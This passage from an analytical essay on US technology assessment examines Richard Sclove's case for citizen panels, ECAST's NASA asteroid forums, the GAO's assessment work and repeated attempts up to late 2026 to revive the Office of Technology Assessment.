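
NASA's experience broadly supports the claim. Work began in April 2014, and the agency had its first results eight months later, in time for its decision. The full report took until August 2015. Panels can therefore give a committee a quick answer on a subject that experts have already studied, but on a new subject the committee would still have to wait for the experts.

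### Objections to lay panels

Some members of Congress worried that citizen panels would usurp their authority. Sclove replies that panels only advise, and that politicians who talk to lobbyists every day will hardly lose power by listening to well-informed citizens. This is a good answer to the objection as stated.

Others thought panels unnecessary because Congress already holds public hearings, but these mainly hear from experts and organised groups. Partisan campaigners can pack open meetings, as they did in August 2009, when they turned many local meetings held by members of Congress on health care into shouting matches. Sclove argues that nobody can pack a consensus conference in this way, because the organisers choose the panel and a facilitator makes sure everyone can speak.

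In making this argument, however, he overstates how representative the panels are. He writes that participants "do not self-select; instead, they are randomly chosen", but elsewhere in the same report he describes Danish panellists as volunteers who answered an invitation or advertisement, and says that they are not a random sample. The second description is accurate, because when the board writes to 2,000 people and 200 reply, it can choose only from those who volunteered.

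Organisers can correct some of the resulting imbalance, but only if people from under-represented groups apply. Nearly 15 per cent of Arizona's population had not finished high school, compared with 1 per cent of those who applied to the Phoenix forum. Choosing panellists by age or education also cannot make up for differences in confidence, curiosity or free time between people who apply and people who don't.

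Daniel Lee Kleinman of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who had helped to organise the 2008 forum, raised a different problem with recruitment in his reply to Sclove's shorter 2010 article (*Forum*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2011). He supported ECAST's aims but objected to the search for "blank slate" participants with no deep commitments on the subject. He argued that this made recruitment harder in a country where few people take part in civic life, and his own research had found that people with commitments could be thoughtful and fair-minded. ECAST limited the number of space enthusiasts because they might dominate the discussion and because NASA already knew their views. That is sensible if the aim is to hear from new people, but a panel without committed people cannot fully represent a public that includes them.

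Kleinman also did not share Sclove's hopes for the internet. Participants in the 2008 forum had often found the online sessions "incoherent and chaotic", and he thought the sessions were not truly deliberative. ECAST had trouble online too. More than 300 people registered on its website for the NASA project, but only 32 actively participated in the moderated discussions.

A more serious danger is that organisers will steer the result through their choice of question, background material and experts. The Danish method guards against this with its mixed steering committee and by letting the panel write its own questions. The NASA forums had less protection. Some NASA managers took ECAST's broad early questions as a challenge to the already controversial mission. Kessler's team decided to concentrate on how to capture an asteroid and leave aside why. The participants therefore chose between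 two versions of the mission, and their votes do not show whether they thought it worth doing.

Panels sometimes propose ideas that they did not hear from others. The Boston panel suggested using biomonitoring data to encourage companies to develop safer chemicals, an idea that academic researchers later judged new. But Sclove accepts that panels often stay within the range of views that experts and stakeholders present to them, so choosing witnesses with a narrow range of views is likely to limit what the report covers.

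The strongest criticism of the American trials is that nobody acts on the results. Sclove himself warns that panels with no chance of influencing a decision could waste money and leave participants frustrated or angry. He suggests that a public body should wait for a panel's report before it decides, and then respond formally, as some British local authorities have agreed to do by contract. This would make panels harder to ignore, but it would also give some grounds for the fear that they might intrude on Congress's authority. In the NASA case, the agency paid attention partly because it had helped to write the questions, but its involvement also limited what the public could say.

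Kleinman thought the problem went deeper than procedure. Like Sclove, he believed nobody can separate technical questions from questions of value, and he wanted seminars to teach policymakers this. He also asked for rigorous evaluation of each method ECAST tried. Such evaluation is still important because much of the evidence on American panels comes from the people who ran them.

### What panels cannot do alone

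Sclove does not think lay panels can correct all the faults he found in the OTA. In particular, they will usually miss how technologies act in combination unless the organisers design the exercise to address this. He helped run such an exercise in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 2002. Seventy residents spent two days comparing descriptions of daily life in a greener city, which covered energy, transport, food, water and waste together. The organisers also gave them questions about the effects on local democracy, such as whether the technologies would change how often people met. He judged the method workable but "somewhat cumbersome".

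Panels also need expert assessments to learn from. The 1993 Dutch panel on animal biotechnology, for example, used an OTA study as its starting point.

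## Who should run the assessments, and what has happened since 2010?

Sclove wanted expert studies and citizen panels to inform each other. If a panel worried about how a technology would affect childhood or race relations, for example, analysts who had been reluctant to raise the subject could then study it. Combining them required an institution that could do both kinds of work, or at least two that cooperated.

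### Five criteria for a new body

Sclove thought a new body should meet five criteria as far as possible:

- It should combine citizen participation with expert analysis, preferably within one institution.
- It should be partly decentralised, quick and collaborative, to keep down costs and delays.
- It should keep trying new methods, evaluate them and adopt those that work.
- It should be strictly non-partisan, although a single study could set out several opposing viewpoints.
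- It should work in the open and publish its results.

In the 1970s, an official inquiry in Canada combined expert and lay evidence. The government asked the judge Thomas Berger to examine a proposed gas pipeline through the northern wilderness. Berger questioned experts in formal hearings and held informal ones in 35 remote towns and settlements, where nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian people testified. The final report included hunters' knowledge of the Beaufort Sea alongside the biologists' evidence, and it influenced the government to reject the original route. The inquiry shows that an official body can learn from local people. But these witnesses lived with the issues and had a great deal at stake, so the inquiry did not test whether an official body can run a panel of disinterested laypeople.

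Sclove doubted that any existing American institution could meet all five criteria. The Congressional Research Service did not publish its reports systematically. The GAO and the NRC did rigorous work but had no experience with laypeople. Executive agencies tended to favour the policies of whichever party held the White House, and universities and think tanks usually had no oversight to guarantee balance. Several people at the GAO and the NRC were personally open to trying citizen panels, but Sclove could not tell whether their institutions would be.

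### Congress or an independent network

Sclove compared two options. The first was a congressional agency, either a new OTA or a unit inside the GAO. It would have official standing from the start and could time its studies to fit legislation. The 1972 act was loose enough that Congress could fund the OTA again and instruct it to include citizens. Sclove saw a political advantage in including them, because opponents had always said that other bodies already did the OTA's work and could not say that about citizen panels. The argument is clever, but it only helps if Congress wants what the panels provide.

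Hardly anyone in Congress had heard of participatory assessment, so its supporters would first have to explain it. The staff of a new agency would also know that Congress had closed the last one. Sclove expected this to make them even more cautious than their predecessors, and therefore unlikely to experiment.

The second option was an independent network of universities, science museums and non-partisan policy organisations, with a base in Washington. The universities would develop and evaluate methods, the museums would host panels and explain the issues to the public, and the policy organisations would deal with decision-makers. The network could choose its own subjects and work for federal agencies and state governments as well as Congress. Its main weakness was that it would have to work harder to get politicians' attention and deliver results when they needed them. Sclove suggested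 giving it something like the OTA's board of senators and representatives.

Sclove thought the network more promising in the short run because it did not need Congress's approval. But the two options could coexist. The network could demonstrate citizen panels until Congress was ready to adopt them, or it could supply the panels while a revived OTA or a stronger GAO did the expert studies.

After fifteen years of failed attempts to revive the OTA, it was sensible not to wait for Congress. But Sclove was not a neutral judge of the options. The network already had a name, Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), and five founding partners: the Wilson Center, the Boston Museum of Science, the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes at Arizona State University, the website ScienceCheerleader and the Loka Institute. Sclove had founded the Loka Institute, and the Wilson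 Center published his report. He names all five partners in the report, so readers could see the connection, but he also praises the Wilson Center's ability to respond "nimbly" to government.

### What became of ECAST

ECAST began work in 2010. About four years later, Sadowski and Guston called it "marginally institutionalized". They credited it with leading American involvement in World Wide Views on Biodiversity, another of the Danish board's international projects, and with winning the agreement to run NASA's asteroid forums. Guston was a principal in ECAST, as the article discloses, so he had no obvious reason to play down its achievements.

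Sadowski and Guston found many American organisations doing some form of technology assessment, but the connections among them "cannot even be called a network". They saw some benefit in this, because no single method could crowd out the others. But nobody coordinated the choice of subjects or made sure the results had any effect. Work clustered around fashionable topics such as privacy and nanotechnology. ECAST had not yet grown into the national institution Sclove had hoped for.

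ECAST had also become narrower than Sclove's original plan. He had proposed a network for both expert and participatory assessment, whereas Sadowski and Guston describe a group oriented towards the participatory kind. ECAST spent the following years developing its panel method and was still organising forums in the early 2020s. Most of its known clients were federal agencies. It did not need its own appropriation, but much of its money came from the government it was supposed to be independent of.

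Sclove had expected the network to be shielded from partisan politics. That was probably true of its museums but less true of the Wilson Center, a founding partner that Sadowski and Guston class as "quasi-governmental". In March 2025 President Trump ordered the center to reduce its work and staff to the legal minimum.

### Would citizens have protected the OTA?

Sclove also argued that participation could help an assessment body survive. He thought the OTA closed partly because it had no citizen panels and no mission to educate the public, and so never built a broad constituency that cared whether it stayed open.

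The Danish Board of Technology is a test case for this claim. It was well known for its consensus conferences, and Sclove held it up as a model for ECAST because it served several clients, stimulated public debate and set its own agenda. But in 2012 it lost its status and funding as a public body, and it carried on as an independent foundation. By 2013 the Flemish parliament had abolished its assessment institute, which had also used participatory methods.

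Both bodies might have closed sooner without public involvement, so neither case proves that it was useless. But the Danish board lost its funding even though it had more public recognition than an American agency could expect from a few panels a year.

Erica Goldman offers a different explanation for the OTA's closure in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), arguing that too few members of Congress ever used the office. Drawing on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, she says that advice affects decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to what the decision-maker needs at the time. The OTA slowly earned credibility and legitimacy, for example by refusing a Pentagon request in 1984 to withdraw its paper on missile defence, but it never became salient.

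Goldman's explanation fits the events of 1995 better than Sclove's, because the members who did not use the office were the ones who voted on its budget. It also suggests a different remedy, since an office that needs more users in Congress should answer members' questions quickly, and citizen panels do not. Panels might still help indirectly if voters pressed their representatives to keep the office, but the Danish experience gives little reason to expect that.

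### Assessment at the GAO

While ECAST ran its forums, the GAO took on the expert side of technology assessment, but it grew into the role slowly. Sadowski and Guston counted only seven GAO assessments since 2002 and thought the function was "somewhat lost within a larger, non-technical organization". They considered the National Academies, which produced 200 to 300 reports a year, the closest thing to a replacement for the OTA.

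In 2019 the GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that it published close to 40 assessments between then and September 2025. It also wrote short explainers called Spotlights, advised members and their staff, and in November 2024 began a series of annual reports on emerging trends. The GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said it could now meet "almost any congressional S&T need". The work continued into 2026, when *Our Book*, a page from EPTA, the network of parliamentary assessment bodies, listed a new American report on three trends that could affect society.

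The GAO's forty assessments in under seven years average about six a year, well below the OTA's output but far more than the GAO was planning when Sclove wrote. But the GAO has no equivalent of the OTA's board, and the services it listed in 2025 did not include citizen panels.

Being part of a larger agency also exposed the team to quarrels unrelated to technology. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to the GAO's budget. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, said this would curb the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Democrats thought it was revenge for the GAO's finding that the White House was illegally withholding money that Congress had voted. Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, reports that about 2,200 jobs were at risk and that officials feared for technology assessment in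 particular. Duffany wrote for the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which campaigns to revive the OTA, but the GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, also told the committee that he would have to curtail investment in science and technology.

The cut did not become law, and the spending act of November 2025 kept the GAO's budget at about its previous level. But the episode supported one of Sclove's doubts about the congressional option, because the accusation of liberal bias that had hurt the OTA now threatened its substitute.

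### Attempts to revive the OTA since 2010

The most serious attempt to bring back the OTA itself came in 2019, when House Democrats proposed $6 million for it in the 2020 spending bill (Cahlink 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House Appropriations Committee approved the money, but the Senate removed it.

That September, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced bills to rename the OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and revise its duties. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, a board would review requests from Congress, and the office would have to be more transparent and avoid duplicating the work of the GAO and the CRS. Sen. Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access and Knowledge*, which announced a later version, says the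 aim was to make the office more responsive to members' needs. Neither account mentions a role for laypeople.

Support for the House bill shrank each time Takano reintroduced it. In 2019 it had 51 co-sponsors, including one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York. It had 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that, all of them Democrats. None of these bills advanced.

Congress had meanwhile commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on government management. The academy's 2019 report recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and creating a congressional science and technology adviser with a small office and a coordinating council. Its main recommendations did not include citizen panels. The CRS notes that the academy did not evaluate reviving the OTA, because Congress had been building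 up the GAO since 2002.

Two other proposals came from Harvard. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) called for a new office with a different name. In the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2020), Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman compared three approaches, including giving the GAO's team more money and autonomy. They also set out how a new, separate office should work. It should deal with ethics as well as technical matters, report faster, serve ordinary members of Congress, pay more attention to markets, and borrow participatory methods from assessment offices abroad.

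Of the main proposals since 2010, this comes closest to what Sclove wanted. Anyone who studied European assessment offices would have come across citizen panels, so the similarity isn't evidence of Sclove's influence. In 2025 Schuman still favoured an independent body with its own budget line, but found it "difficult to imagine this happening under the current circumstances".

In May 2025 Takano and 33 other House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart the OTA, about a quarter of its last annual budget. In their letter, they praised the office's "extensive input from external experts" and did not mention citizens or Sclove. The OTA again received no funding.

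In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, published two draft bills that would build on the existing bodies instead of restoring the OTA. One, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would give the GAO's team a basis in law for ten years and authorise $13.4 million a year. The team would have "complete research independence", and any member of Congress, not just a committee, could request its help.

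The second draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, takes up the National Academy of Public Administration's idea of a science and technology adviser. The leaders of the two chambers would choose the adviser from candidates at the CRS and the GAO. The commission's summary says that experts from industry and academia would brief members and staff monthly, but the bill itself mentions only "leaders in technology industries". Sclove had worried that organised interests would have too much say in assessment, and this wording would give one of them, the technology industry, a regular role in briefing Congress.

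Neither draft provides for citizen participation or mentions Sclove. The commission presented them as discussion drafts and was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor them. Neither appears to have been introduced by early December 2026.

By then Takano had tried again. On 29 October 2026 he introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act with three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Artificial intelligence had become a leading argument for revival. Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026) had argued that month for bringing back the office "in the age of AI", and the sponsors' statements in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) refer to AI repeatedly. Obernolte also said that better advice would help Congress avoid "unnecessarily hindering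 innovation", whereas in 1970 industry had feared that technology assessment would hinder it.

The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps the OTA's archive, supports the bill. The two-week limit would address the old complaint about slow reports and might attract the regular users Goldman thinks the office needs. But no citizen panel could work that fast, though the office could still use panels for longer studies. Takano described it as "an office of independent experts", and Will's account of the bill mentions neither laypeople nor Sclove.

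The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. It specifies no funding, so even if it passed, the office would need the appropriation that Congress has refused the OTA since 1995.
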